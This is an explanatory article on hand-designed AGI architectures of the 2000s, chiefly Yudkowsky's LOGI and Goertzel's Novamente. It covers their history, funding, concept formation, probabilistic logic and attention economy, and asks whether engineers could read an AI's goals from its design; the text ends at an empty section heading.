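# Hand-designed AGI architectures of the 2000s (LOGI, Novamente) and what they led people to expect about seeing an AI's motives

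## What a hand-designed AGI architecture was

A hand-designed AGI architecture is a plan for a general-purpose artificial mind in which engineers decide beforehand what the parts are, what each part does and how the parts interact. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and reason across many domains. Researchers call such a plan a cognitive architecture. Its parts are often modules, which are pieces of software that each handle one job, such as language or memory, and exchange results with the rest. In the early 2000s a handful of people wrote such plans in great detail. The two best documented are Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), or LOGI, and Novamente, the work of the mathematician Ben Goertzel and a small company. Both men expected engineers to design an AI's goals along with its other parts, so their plans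 are useful for examining whether a builder can look inside an AI and find out what its goals are.

Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) that this line of research had never had a name and that their book was giving it one. In 2001 Goertzel was still calling the same ambition "real AI", which was also the book's working title. The two admitted that their definition of AGI was loose. It required a system to have some understanding and control of itself, to solve varied problems in varied settings, and to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. They distinguished AGI from purely theoretical work on the nature of intelligence, which did not cover how to build the software, and from "narrow AI", which included most of the field, such as programs that played chess, diagnosed diseases or drove cars.

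### Why anyone wanted the whole mind at once

Most AI researchers around 2000 worked on single tasks because their predecessors had failed to solve the general problem. AGI had such a bad reputation that Goertzel and Pennachin felt they had to explain how it differed from a perpetual motion machine. They objected to the respectable view that solutions to narrow problems would add up to general intelligence, arguing that the best way to build one ability by itself is often very different from the best way to build it inside a complete mind.

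Goertzel had encountered an example of this at Webmind, an earlier company, and described it in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001). The team had tried to get its system to learn language from texts alone, which worked badly, so it turned to databases of explicit rules written by linguists. The rules worked well enough for some purposes. But a mind meant to develop has to be able to revise such rules from its own experience, so the team had to go back and build new mechanisms that a stand-alone language product would not have needed.

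Yudkowsky reached a similar position by analogy with biology. A heart can't catch prey by itself, but it supplies oxygen to the rest of the body, and an animal without one dies. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was likewise a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another, and accused the field of AI of "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain all of intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that the popular methods (search trees, neural networks, genetic algorithms) had caught on because each works without much other machinery. Yudkowsky was much more impressed by EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb, but hardly anyone reused its ideas. Yudkowsky guessed that this was because its source code was closed and nobody could rebuild it in an afternoon.

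Human designers also have an advantage over evolution because they can plan several interdependent parts and install them together, while evolution can add a part only if it is immediately useful. Yudkowsky therefore expected a designed AI to start as a complete but very stupid mind, whose limited intelligence would help build the rest of the AI.

These arguments explain why single methods had disappointed better than they show that anybody knew the right set of parts. Yudkowsky conceded that being a supersystem is not enough and that it has to be the right one. Integration had also failed before, in Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large national effort to put all the pieces together. Goertzel and Pennachin blamed the project's lack of an underlying theory of mind and complained that other researchers had wrongly concluded that integration itself was the mistake. In 2007 neither side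 could point to a working general system, and Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that none of the approaches in the book they edited had yet proved successful.

### People, dates and money

Webmind came first. Goertzel had taught mathematics, computer science and psychology at universities in the United States, New Zealand and Australia. In 1997 he moved back to America and founded the company, first called Intelligenesis, with Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst. He began writing the code that April. Pazer's family provided the seed money in early 1998. Wealthy readers of the *Wall Street Journal* invested next, after a newspaper column about the company, followed by a small Chicago venture firm and Andy Siciliano, a retired derivatives trader who put in his own money and became chief executive. The company planned to use parts of the unfinished AI to predict financial markets while it built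 the rest.

This was a big operation for AGI work. In his curriculum vitae, Goertzel (2021) puts the total private investment at $21 million. The company had 130 people at one point, 60 of them in Brazil, but never more than 45 AI staff, according to the Real AI Institute, a nonprofit that some of the AI staff set up after the company closed at the start of April 2001. The staff left behind 750,000 lines of Java. Goertzel considered the system three-quarters finished, but it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it.

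The project had shrunk by the middle of 2001, when the institute appealed for $500,000 to support two scientists in the United States and twelve engineers and scientists in Brazil for a year. Novamente, which was both a company and a design, lasted longer. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) dates it from 2001 to 2008. Goertzel's curriculum vitae lists a team of 15 programmers and scientists plus two people in sales, while a September 2008 profile on the website Conscious Robots puts the company's staff at more than 20. Customers paid for most of the work. The company won over 20 consulting contracts, including language software for US Army intelligence, data mining for medical and financial clients, and virtual dogs for online worlds. Goertzel also lists a $100,000 grant for AGI research from the Jeffrey Epstein Foundation in 2001.

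Goertzel and Pennachin thought contract work was healthy for the design because every stage of the system had to be applied to a real problem, but they admitted that it made the choice of what to build next harder. They reported in their book that about a quarter of the Novamente design existed as code, and estimated that the rest would take one or two years. Similar forecasts recur throughout this history. In the same notice that warned of its bankruptcy, Webmind Inc. gave mid-2002 as the scheduled completion date for a human-level AI, and the Real AI Institute hoped to put a "baby" mind on its website by March of that year.

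Yudkowsky's work involved far less software. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute was a charity that asked the public for donations. On 15 June 2001 it released Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), or CFAI, a nearly book-length work on how to design an AI's goal system. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. The two camps knew each other's work. CFAI opens with praise from Goertzel, who signs as Webmind's chief technology officer although Webmind had closed ten weeks earlier.

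Yudkowsky announced the draft of LOGI by email on 21 April 2002, as a chapter for a book that Goertzel and Pennachin were assembling. LOGI describes a mind in five levels, from program code up to deliberate thought. It had no implementation, and the editors placed it at the conceptual design stage. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, came out in hardcover on 30 November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007, and it contains both the LOGI and Novamente designs.

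The book's other chapters show how little the contributors agreed on. Pei Wang's NARS, begun at Peking University in 1983, is a reasoning program designed to work with too little knowledge and time. It uses a logic of uncertainty that Wang devised in place of probability theory. Peter Voss's a2i2 combined several neural-network learning methods in one shared network. Marcus Hutter's AIXI was more a mathematical result than a design to build. It defines an agent that would do as well as possible at maximising any given measure of success if it had unlimited memory and speed.

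### Mechanism, content and operation

The claim that programmers can "see inside" a designed mind can mean several things, and a thermostat is enough to show the differences. CFAI uses one as its simplest example of goal-directed behaviour. The thermostat switches on the air conditioning when the room reaches 74 degrees Fahrenheit and the heating when it falls to 72, which steers the house towards 73. The number 73 need not appear anywhere in the device, in which case a reader has to infer it from the two rules.

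Now suppose a manufacturer gives the thermostat a memory. It keeps one target temperature for each hour of the day, and all 24 targets start at 73. When somebody turns the dial, the program moves that hour's target halfway to the temperature they chose. The thermostat heats when the room is a degree below the target and cools when it is a degree above.

The *mechanism* is the code that engineers write, here the halfway rule, the one-degree margins and the table with its starting values. It is the same in every house, and an engineer can read all of it before the first unit ships.

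The *content* is what the system acquires. If someone asks for 77 degrees at six o'clock three evenings in a row, the target for that hour goes from 73 to 75, then to 76, then to 76.5. Nobody at the factory could have known that figure, but it can be read by opening the memory. A reader can't tell from the figure alone whether the person likes a warm kitchen or had left a window open.

The *operation* is what code and data do together when the system runs. Suppose the thermostat hangs beside the oven. In January, cooking warms the sensor past its target, so the heating shuts off and the bedrooms go cold, even though the code has no bug and the 24 numbers are reasonable. To predict this, somebody has to know about the oven. Otherwise they have to run the system and check the bedrooms.

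The three are much more distinct in a mind. CFAI illustrates the difference between the first two with the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories. Human genes hold a limited amount of information about how to wire it, but it then stores a lifetime of memories. The architecture is bounded, while "cognitive content is open-ended", as Yudkowsky puts it. A team might hope to keep the whole mechanism of an AGI simple enough for its members to read and understand, but it can't hope to do the same for the content unless it enters the content by hand. Cyc, which Lenat began in the mid-1980s, took that approach and employed trained staff to enter common-sense knowledge in a logical notation. Novamente and LOGI left most of that work to learning.

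Webmind's engineers had designed every part of their system, but they had to run it to find out how the parts would behave together. By early 2001 it had millions of nodes, billions of links and hundreds of numerical settings, which governed things like how speculative its reasoning was and how freely it associated ideas. The engineers could look up any setting, but they could not work out from the code which combination would make the system think well. They had to experiment, and the system was too slow for the experiments they needed. This was a problem of performance, so it does not directly prove anything about motives.

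### Designed and trained systems

To make a trained system, such as a large language model, engineers instead choose the layout of a network and write a procedure that automatically adjusts the numbers in it, using large amounts of data, until its outputs improve. Goertzel describes this approach as making little attempt to derive the details of the architecture from an idea of what a mind is. The hand-written mechanism is fairly small, and the system's behaviour comes mainly from its content, the numbers, which no person wrote. The training code has no component built to hold the system's goals. The contrast with hand-designed architectures is one of degree, since Webmind already used simulated evolution and methods resembling neural networks, and Yudkowsky thought neural networks might be useful for propping up an early AI. But in those designs, learning was supposed to happen inside a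 structure that people had laid out and labelled.

The designed systems look promising to anyone worried about an AI's motives because their parts are labeled. Webmind had a "psyche module" for feelings, goals and motivations, separate from its modules for reasoning and language. CFAI has a diagram that shows goals as boxes, with numbers for how desirable each one is. But according to a note beside the diagram, a box named "Goal B" may stand for a tangle of memories and abstracted experiences, with no single data structure behind it. An engineer could therefore know exactly where the goals are and how the machine uses them, and still have to interpret what the machine has learned to understand what any goal means. This raises the question of whether engineers who design the part of LOGI, Novamente or a related system that holds the goals thereby know the machine's motives.

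## LOGI: five levels and the formation of concepts

A goal in LOGI is a description made of concepts, and most of the paper is about how an AI would acquire those concepts. Its theory of mind is called deliberative general intelligence, or DGI. When the draft came out, Yudkowsky called it the institute's "shot" at a general theory of intelligence (*Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*).

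### One principle or many parts

Yudkowsky began the theory by accusing AI researchers of "physics envy". He pointed out that everybody in AI already knows the bottom layer, ones and zeros, and that the difficulty is deciding what to build out of them. Researchers had instead tried one property of the brain after another, such as its parallelism or use of deduction, and dropped each when it failed.

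Goertzel disagreed that single methods lack generality. On SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI that he and Yudkowsky both used, he argued that any all-purpose optimiser, including simulated evolution and some neural networks, has a kind of general intelligence but uses too many resources. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Patterns and intelligence*, traced the disagreement to two definitions of a pattern. Goertzel defined a pattern in X as something similar to X but simpler. He measured the complexity of a string of ones and zeros by the size of the smallest Turing machine (an idealised computer) that produces it. Yudkowsky counted anything that gives a useful approximation to X and takes less computation as a pattern in X.

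The two definitions give opposite results for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue followed a far simpler procedure than Kasparov did, so on Goertzel's definition it had the stronger pattern. But it had to search many millions of positions a second to match Kasparov, who considered about two, so on Yudkowsky's definition Kasparov's pattern was enormously stronger. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky called evolution and neural networks "generic", because anyone can apply them to any problem but they don't make most problems much easier. Both men thought these methods needed too much computation to produce a mind by themselves, so much of their disagreement was over the meaning of the word "general".

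### Code and modalities

LOGI's five levels are code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, and each rests on the one before it. Yudkowsky believed that AI's most damaging mistake had been to program a high level directly and leave out the levels beneath it. He imagined a research team that doesn't know a processor can add two 32-bit numbers by applying a few fixed rules to their bits. The team instead enters every sum as a separate fact (two and two make four, twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven), which requires about 18 billion billion entries. Its members soon start discussing a "common-sense problem" for addition. Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy was partly unfair and did not prove that real AI projects had failed for this reason.

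Programmers write all of the code level, and Yudkowsky worried that their training would mislead them. A good programmer works out how to solve a problem and then translates the solution into code. In an AI, this copies the programmer's conclusions but leaves out the process that reached them. Changing one random bit in an ordinary running program also does far more damage than a similar disturbance in a network of neurons, so designers would have to add the tolerance for error that brains get from being made of neurons. He expected much of the work to be getting the AI to have certain experiences and form certain concepts, rather than programming.

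A modality is a subsystem that turns raw input into perceived features, as human vision turns light into edges, surfaces and objects. Its structure comes from genes and exposure to the world in people, but in an AI the programmers would supply it, because they know beforehand what the modality has to do. Yudkowsky required every modality to run in both directions. Feature detectors build perceived objects from raw data, and feature controllers turn a description into a mental image, which lets the AI picture things that are not in front of it.

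Yudkowsky based this partly on anatomy. In cats, about ten times as many nerve fibres run from the visual cortex back to the relay station that feeds it as run forwards, and he wrote that nobody had a standard explanation. Ben Houston, a fourth-year student of cognitive science and neuroscience, replied in *RE: PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) that quite a few papers already linked these fibres to the control of image contrast. The fibres are therefore weak evidence for feature controllers in the brain, though the design only requires that programmers be able to build such controllers.

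For an early AI, Yudkowsky advised against copying human vision, which is very complicated and suits an environment that the AI does not live in. He suggested small virtual worlds inside the computer, each with a modality to match, and proposed three in order of difficulty:

- billiard balls that obey Newton's laws;
- a Go board of 100 by 100 points (the usual board has 19 by 19);
- program code in some simple language.

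In each of them the AI would receive the world's own data, such as the true position of a billiard ball, and would not have to work it out from patterns of light. Evolved senses devote most of their machinery to that kind of reconstruction, and Yudkowsky called leaving it out a dangerous step away from biology. But he thought a programmer would gain very little by scrambling the data and then writing a modality to unscramble it. The modality would mainly be for building features on top of the data, which for billiard balls might be size, colour, motion, and which balls form a group.

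To choose the features, Yudkowsky drew on the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on colour. Natural surfaces differ in how they reflect light along roughly five to seven dimensions, so an eye with three kinds of colour receptor can't tell them all apart. But daylight varies in only three ways, according to measurements under 622 conditions, and three kinds of receptor are just enough to correct for this, so a surface looks the same colour from noon to sunset. Yudkowsky concluded that a modality should make the same thing look the same. A modality for code would therefore have to present a program that uses a loop and one that calls itself as the same algorithm if both compute the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. He hoped this sense would later help the AI improve its own program.

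### What a concept has to do

When Yudkowsky pictured a triangular light bulb, he saw a pyramid of glass with smoothed edges, in what he estimated was less than a second. In that time his mind had selected shape, rather than colour or line width, as the relevant part of "triangular", turned a flat triangle into a solid, and rounded the edges because sharp glass cuts people. He explicitly offered this as an introduction to the subject, not as evidence. The example shows what he wanted a concept to do, and why he thought a bare label linked to other labels could not do it.

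The central part of a concept in LOGI is its kernel, a pattern that the AI abstracts from experience and stores. Yudkowsky set three requirements for it:

1. The kernel has to work in both directions with a modality. The AI must be able to use it to recognise a red ball, and also to turn an imagined ball red.
2. It needs enough internal structure for the AI to combine concepts selectively, as with the light bulb.
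3. The AI must be able to produce new kernels from its own experience with a realistic amount of computing.

He considered each of these a serious problem and thought the difficulties multiply when a designer has to solve all three together. The first alone rules out some obvious solutions. Training a neural network to respond to red is easy, since a teacher only has to show it red and non-red things, but there is no equally obvious way to teach it to impose red. If the network is scored on how strongly its result triggers the red detector, the best-scoring answer to "imagine a red lemon" may be a flat red patch in the outline of a lemon, whereas a person's mental picture keeps the curve and texture of the skin. LOGI supplies a partial representation for simple cases, but not one that meets all three requirements for concepts in general.

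### Red keys

The simple case is a game in which the AI has to choose, from a large set of objects, the one that opens a lock. The hidden rule is that red objects are keys. Yudkowsky gave no figures, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose the AI perceives colour as three numbers from 0 to 100, for red, green and blue, and five objects have opened the lock:

(92, 12, 13), (80, 14, 7), (90, 8, 13), (82, 16, 10), (86, 10, 7)

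Averaging each number gives a centre of (86, 12, 10). The squared distances of the five keys from that centre are 45, 49, 41, 32 and 13, which add up to 180, so the spread (the root of the average squared distance) is √(180/5) = 6. If the colours of all the objects in the game were spread evenly over the whole range, the same calculation would give a spread of 50. The keys' colours are bunched much more tightly than that, so the AI has found something worth storing. Its kernel for "red" consists of the name of a feature (colour), the centre and the spread.

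The AI then recognises red by measuring an object's distance from the centre. An object coloured (82, 10, 14) is 6 units away, or one spread, and is a good red. One at (74, 24, 16) is three spreads away and doubtful, and an orange one at (86, 54, 10) is seven spreads away. So the concept has typical members and a fuzzy edge, as human categories do. To imagine a blue ball as red, the AI loads (86, 12, 10) into the controller for that ball's colour and leaves its size and position unchanged. An engineer who inspected this kernel would understand it quickly, because it refers to a feature that programmers had built and named.

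Even this kernel contains more than the AI would get by ignoring size and shape. The AI's colour sense is a smooth space with no boundary around red, so the centre and the spread are new information that the AI has to work out from experience. The older view in AI and formal logic was that abstraction means discarding information, so that you get "red" by keeping the colour and dropping everything else. Yudkowsky added that a concept also lets the AI perceive things it could not perceive before. Suppose the correct key is red, then green, then red again. A search for clusters fails because no single cluster of colours covers the correct keys and leaves out the other objects. An AI that already has the concepts "red" and "green" can notice that the colours alternate.

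LOGI divides the formation of a concept into stages, and the game goes through all of them. The AI first needs experiences, here its record of successful and failed choices, which it groups into keys and non-keys. A process running constantly in the background then produces a hint that the keys look alike in colour, and a more careful process checks it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: DGI Paper*, explained that the process that finds the hint can be simpler and sloppier than the one that checks it, and can work in an entirely different way. If the hint passes the check, the AI creates a new concept, derives the kernel from the stored examples and connects the concept to the rest of its mind. Yudkowsky would not call the concept integrated until the AI was using it. He guessed that comparing whatever the AI has in mind with a large stock of concepts might take more computation than anything else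 it does.

### Why clustering can't find "five"

Clustering on a single feature fails when the rule combines two features, for instance if the keys are large when red and small when blue. It fails more completely when no feature matches the rule at all. In Yudkowsky's example, a person soon sees that the strings "hcfrb", "yhumd", "exbvb" and "gxqrc" have five letters each, while "ndaxfw", "qiqa", "r", "rvm" and "zinw" do not. An AI whose modality has no feature for number has nothing to cluster on, however many other features it discards.

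LOGI's solution is a procedure in which the AI remembers one example of five things, such as "hcfrb", and pairs its letters with those of the new string, using each letter once. All the letters of "gxqrc" and "hcfrb" pair up, so "gxqrc" counts as five. With "qiqa", the final "b" of "hcfrb" is left over, so the string doesn't count as five. Nothing in the procedure is specific to numbers. Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter that solves analogy puzzles about letters, had already used such pairings for a different purpose.

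The AI can also alter a concept that has working parts. Allowing leftovers in the new string turns "five" into "five or more", and allowing them in the remembered example turns it into "five or fewer". (Yudkowsky's text has these two the wrong way round.) Comparing two new groups with each other gives "the same number as". A ready-made counter from the programmer would save the AI this work, but a counter for billiard balls would not count groups of balls, events, or the AI's own thoughts unless the programmer had anticipated each case, and an AI that tried to modify the counter's code would probably break it.

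The AI would learn the concept "five" through a series of small games, which Yudkowsky called microtasks. It might first have to divide nine pegs among rooms with four, three and two holes, and so learn to match things one to one. Later it would have to choose repeatedly between options, where the one with five balls is always right. It would pass after ten correct choices in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening by luck when there are two options each time.

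The AI might also pass with the wrong concept. If it spends a roughly fixed time on each ball, groups of five will all take about as long to process, and it could learn to pick "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand". Yudkowsky knew of a real case in which psychologists had credited infants with a sense of number, until Clearfield and Mix found in 1999 that the infants were responding to the total length of the outlines they saw. Programmers who watched the AI win ten times in a row would have no reason to suspect a mistake. To find it, they would have to examine the concept itself or devise a game in which number and processing time vary independently.

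### Who supplies the concepts

In LOGI, engineers write the machinery that forms concepts, and the AI forms the concepts. The paper's detailed account of kernels can make it look as if engineers write the concepts too. Yudkowsky wrote that the second-worst error in AI was failing to separate what programmers can build in from what a mind has to learn. People aren't born knowing about butterflies, but their visual machinery can form a butterfly category after they have seen some, and the category stays connected to those memories and to related categories such as fluttering. He expected a hand-made butterfly concept to be much poorer, even if its author understood the theory perfectly.

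Yudkowsky thought that concepts supplied by programmers had two defects, which he called "opacity" and "isolation". Opacity means that the AI can't take the concept apart and modify it. Isolation means that the AI has missed everything it would have learned while forming the concept itself. For example, an AI that has "triangle" but has never acquired "pyramid" is less likely to be able to imagine a triangular light bulb. Yudkowsky did allow programmers to make a few concepts to get the system started, because the AI has to understand something like a button before it can play a game with buttons. But he wanted programmers to make them with hand-operated versions of the AI's own concept-forming tools, and he wanted the AI to replace these concepts as early as possible.

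Yudkowsky warned that it would be unhealthy for human programming ability to play a permanent role in learning or tuning kernels, and he predicted malfunctions if it did. If the process needed help, the AI's own reasoning should provide it once that reasoning was good enough. This advice makes sense for building a capable mind, but it also means the AI would steadily replace the few concepts its programmers had written themselves.

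### Thoughts and deliberation

The AI stores concepts for reuse but builds each thought for the moment. A thought is a structure of concepts that changes what the AI has in mind, as hearing "a red lemon" changes a listener's mental picture. Programmers would write general processes called sequiturs (Yudkowsky's term) to suggest thoughts, and other processes to judge whether a suggestion is interesting enough to pursue. For example, a sequitur might detect that the thing under consideration fits a stored concept and produce a thought of the form "X is a Y!". That thought draws attention to the match and makes "Why is X a Y?" a likely next thought. The programmers write the sequitur without knowing which Xs and Ys it will connect.

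Beliefs fall between concepts and thoughts, because the AI stores them but they are built like sentences. In Yudkowsky's account, if the AI believes that all red billiard balls are gigantic, every red billiard ball it imagines should be gigantic, unless it doubts the belief. If it encounters a small one, it should notice the violation, trace it back to the belief, and question the belief. Yudkowsky would not count a stored sentence as a belief if it had none of these effects. Someone trying to find out what the AI believed would therefore have to know both what a stored item appears to mean and how it affects the rest of the system.

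Deliberation consists of sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design something in pursuit of the AI's goals. The AI supplies nearly all of what happens at this level. Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to write a fixed reasoning algorithm for it, because he wanted a line of thought that could be interrupted without collapsing. He considered the sentence "This sentence is false" as an example. An AI built on his plan would probably loop at first. After a few rounds it might notice that its thoughts were repeating, think about that, and then prove that the loop never ends. He added that nobody would know whether this worked until somebody tried it.

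Yudkowsky also ranked four ways an AI's model can fit the world, from weakest to strongest. The first is simple correspondence, which he distrusted because it may exist only in the programmer's mind. The second is a model that predicts what will happen. The third lets the AI choose well among given actions, and the fourth lets it invent new actions to reach a result it has described. These are tests of performance, and an AI could pass all of them with concepts no human had thought of.

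### Early criticism

Yudkowsky sent the draft to the SL4 list on 7 April 2002, two weeks before the wider announcement, and Houston sent comments the next morning. Besides the point about nerve fibres, Houston objected to the claim that human thinking is serial overall, because he thought it was parallel at every level except for a few bottlenecks, such as speech. He also asked why the part on thoughts never mentioned working memory, the standard psychological term for what a person is holding in mind, when it seemed to describe exactly that. Some of his other corrections were to figures, such as the firing speed of neurons, and had little effect on the design.

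In *RE: DGI Paper*, Goertzel (2002) complained that Yudkowsky used "perception", "imagery" and "concept" in slightly unusual ways without defining them. LOGI makes all thinking depend on some kind of imagery, but it seemed to Goertzel that people sometimes move from one abstraction to the next without any. He wrote that visual thinking works well for calculus but relatively poorly for abstract algebra, whose symmetries are nothing like those of the space people live in. Yudkowsky replied that a new mathematical concept involves plenty of imagery, but not the sensory kind. Goertzel answered that in that case he still didn't know what "imagery" meant. His complaint is fair, because if imagery covers anything a mind can attend to, the claim that all thought uses it is hard to test.

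They also disagreed about where new concepts come from. Yudkowsky held that people generalise from what they have in mind at the time, without blending the internal representations of old concepts, and that an AI shouldn't start out by blending them either. Goertzel thought that a mind that never recombined the insides of its concepts would produce very little that was new. He wrote that the five levels could stand on their own but "can't run", and were "fine for dogs and bunnies". The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's theory partly supported Goertzel. Otherwise both men relied on introspection, as Goertzel readily acknowledged, and neither had a program that could settle the matter.

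While editing a draft, Yudkowsky came across *Perceptual Symbol Systems*, a 1999 paper by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. It already contained one of DGI's main foundations, the idea that concepts are built from perceptual experience and combine to create mental images, and Yudkowsky gave Barsalou full credit for publishing it first. In his conclusion, Yudkowsky conceded that his own paper was "descriptive rather than a constructive account", meaning that it describes what the parts of a mind do but not how to make them. It gives the least guidance on how to make the kernel, offering only three requirements and a method that works for "red".

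He intended to start building as soon as his institute found the money. There is no record that anyone implemented the five levels. The closest evidence from working software came from older programs that shared some of the ideas. EURISKO could rewrite its own rules of thumb because Lenat had found a way to break them into meaningful pieces, which he described as the hardest part of the job. Copycat found analogies by matching parts, but its programmers had supplied all its concepts, and it never learned a new one.

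## Novamente: one store of knowledge and the processes that act on it

Novamente, unlike LOGI, existed partly as working software. Its engineers wanted several very different methods, including logic and simulated evolution, to work on the same body of knowledge, so that each could use what the others had just found. This required a single format that every method could read and change. Goertzel wrote in *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* that connecting the best programs from separate research teams instead was unlikely to work.

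### Atoms and MindAgents

The format is a network of nodes and links, which the designers called Atoms. A node can stand for a particular thing (one egg, one couch), a general concept, a number, a perception or a small program. A link records a relation. For example, an InheritanceLink from "New York" to "megalopolis" means that New York is a megalopolis. Links can join more than two nodes and can point to other links, so the system can record Joe's belief that the Earth is flat without treating it as true. Engineers can give a node an English name, but most Atoms have none.

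Each Atom has a truth value and an attention value. The truth value consists of a strength, which is a probability, and a weight of evidence. A strength of 0.8 that rests on ten observations is easier to overturn than one that rests on a thousand. The attention value consists of short-term importance, which affects how much processing the Atom gets now, and long-term importance, which affects whether it stays in memory. Goertzel and Pennachin saw this as uniting the two main schools of AI, with truth values coming from logic and attention values from neural networks.

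The system stores skills as small programs in a language called Combo, which the team designed for Novamente. It can turn a fact into a skill. For example, if it has learned that moving an object sometimes reveals an egg, it can write a program that looks for objects and moves them.

The processes that act on the Atoms are called MindAgents. On each machine, they take turns running briefly. Some periodically go through every Atom, while others start from a few important ones and build on those. In their book, Goertzel and Pennachin described seven existing cognitive MindAgents and nine planned ones. They used MindAgents to fix the slowness of Webmind, which had made every node an independent software agent, so a moderately large installation had to run millions of agents. A comparable Novamente system would need only hundreds of MindAgents. They reported that the new architecture ran about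 a thousand times faster and used about a hundredth of the memory.

### Probabilistic logic

Probabilistic Logic Networks, or PLN, is the part of Novamente that draws conclusions from uncertain knowledge. Its basic rule of deduction estimates how often As are Cs from what the system knows about As, Bs and Cs:

s_AC = s_AB s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

Here s_AB is the proportion of As that are Bs, s_B is the proportion of all things under consideration that are Bs, and the other symbols work the same way. In an invented example, A is the eggs that a player called Bill hides, B is the eggs in low places, and C is the eggs that the youngest child finds. Bill puts 80% of his eggs in low places (s_AB = 0.8), and the child finds 90% of low eggs (s_BC = 0.9). Half of all eggs are in low places (s_B = 0.5), and the child finds 60% of all eggs (s_C = 0.6).

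The first term covers Bill's low eggs and gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second covers his high eggs, and for this the system has to work out how often the child finds high eggs in general. Out of 100 eggs, 50 are low and the child finds 45 of them. The child finds 60 in all, so 15 must come from the 50 high ones, a rate of 0.3. That adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the child should find 78% of Bill's eggs.

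The formula follows from elementary probability if Bill's low eggs are as easy to find as anyone else's low eggs, and likewise for his high ones. If Bill tapes his low eggs to the underside of the couch, 78% is probably too high. *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2008) discusses this weakness using the example of penguins. All penguins are birds and, in the example, 90% of birds fly, so the formula gives the claim that penguins fly a strength of 0.9.

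They proposed two protections. The system should reason from the nearest category first, and use broader categories only for what the nearer ones leave out. When two estimates of the same thing differ wildly, the system should not average them. If it has much more evidence that penguins don't fly, it should discard the 0.9 estimate or set it aside as a doubtful hypothesis. Both protections work only if the system already knows something about penguins. If it doesn't, it will conclude, as a person might, that penguins probably fly.

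PLN also makes inferences that are riskier than deductions, and gives them less certainty. For example, if Jim runs a US company that sells widgets in Mexico, and Widgco is such a company, the system can guess that Jim runs Widgco. PLN allows circular reasoning, which most logical systems forbid. Goertzel and Pennachin expected the truth values throughout the network to settle into rough agreement, which they thought would resemble the behaviour of some neural networks more than a formal proof.

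Long chains of uncertain steps are also difficult to handle. If the system replaces each probability with a range that is certain to contain it, the range tends to widen to everything from 0 to 1 after a few steps. Goertzel and colleagues instead used a range calculated to have a stated probability of containing the system's estimate after a stated number of further observations. In one of their examples, which uses a probability of 90% and ten further observations, the strength of "A is B" lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and that of "B is C" between 0.7 and 0.8. The deduced range for "A is C" is about 0.62 to 0.74, which is still narrow enough to use. The calculation assumes a particular shape for the uncertainty, and the result may be wrong if that shape doesn't fit.

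### Evolved programs and mined patterns

PLN needs rules and facts to work on, and the system can get new ones from MOSES, which Moshe Looks described in a 2006 doctoral thesis at Washington University. MOSES looks for small programs that do well on some measure, such as how often they achieve a goal or how surprising a pattern they detect. Like other evolutionary methods, it tests many candidates and uses the best to produce more. It also builds a statistical model of what good candidates have in common and uses it to generate the next ones, whereas ordinary simulated evolution varies and recombines the best candidates more or less at random.

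The method can in principle find any kind of program, but the search becomes too slow as programs get larger. Goertzel and Pennachin planned to divide large problems into small ones, each with its own short program, and thought people did much the same. When Goertzel described the AGISim work, the team had done little to evolve programs with complex control structures, so this part of the plan was largely untested.

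Pattern mining takes less computation and is cruder. It searches for combinations of Atoms that occur together often, or more often than chance would predict, and passes them on to the other methods. The clearest example of a learned result comes from Novamente's commercial work on genetics, where the software analysed how active different genes were at successive moments. One rule that Goertzel and Pennachin published concerns five genes. When three of them have low activity and a fourth, SWI5, is high, both SWI5 and the fifth gene, ACE2, become more active. If SWI5 is extremely high, ACE2 still rises but SWI5 falls.

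A biologist can read that rule immediately because the genes were already named in the input data. The two men considered Novamente significantly better at this than decision trees or traditional statistics, but their chapter gives no figures for the comparison. They acknowledged that their results so far had more to do with data mining than with general intelligence.

### An economy of attention

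All of these methods can produce far more Atoms than a computer has time to think about. Goertzel proposed to ration the time with two artificial currencies, one for short-term and one for long-term importance. In each cycle the system updates an Atom's short-term balance as follows:

new balance = old balance − rent + (fee × number of uses) + rewards

Suppose an Atom has 20 units, the rent is 4, the fee is 2 and there are no rewards (these numbers are also invented). If MindAgents use it three times in a cycle, it ends with 22. If they ignore it, it reaches zero after five cycles. Below a threshold the system stops charging rent, because an Atom far below zero could not become important again quickly when something new happened. The Atoms above the threshold make up the system's short-term memory, so Novamente has no separate component for it.

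The long-term currency works similarly, except that rent can depend on how much memory an Atom uses. When memory runs short, the system deletes the Atoms with the lowest long-term balances. The system can't convert one currency into the other, because Goertzel did not want an Atom to get attention now just because it had been useful for years.

Currency also moves between Atoms. If thinking about drawers often leads to thinking about eggs, the system transfers some of the balance of "egg" to "drawer", so a MindAgent is more likely to pick "drawer" next time. MindAgents also have balances, which they spend on processor time. They earn currency by contributing to the system's goals, which are themselves Atoms with their own funds. A process that helps to achieve goals can therefore buy more processor time. The team had built only an incomplete prototype of the economy when Goertzel described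 it.

### Where new concepts come from

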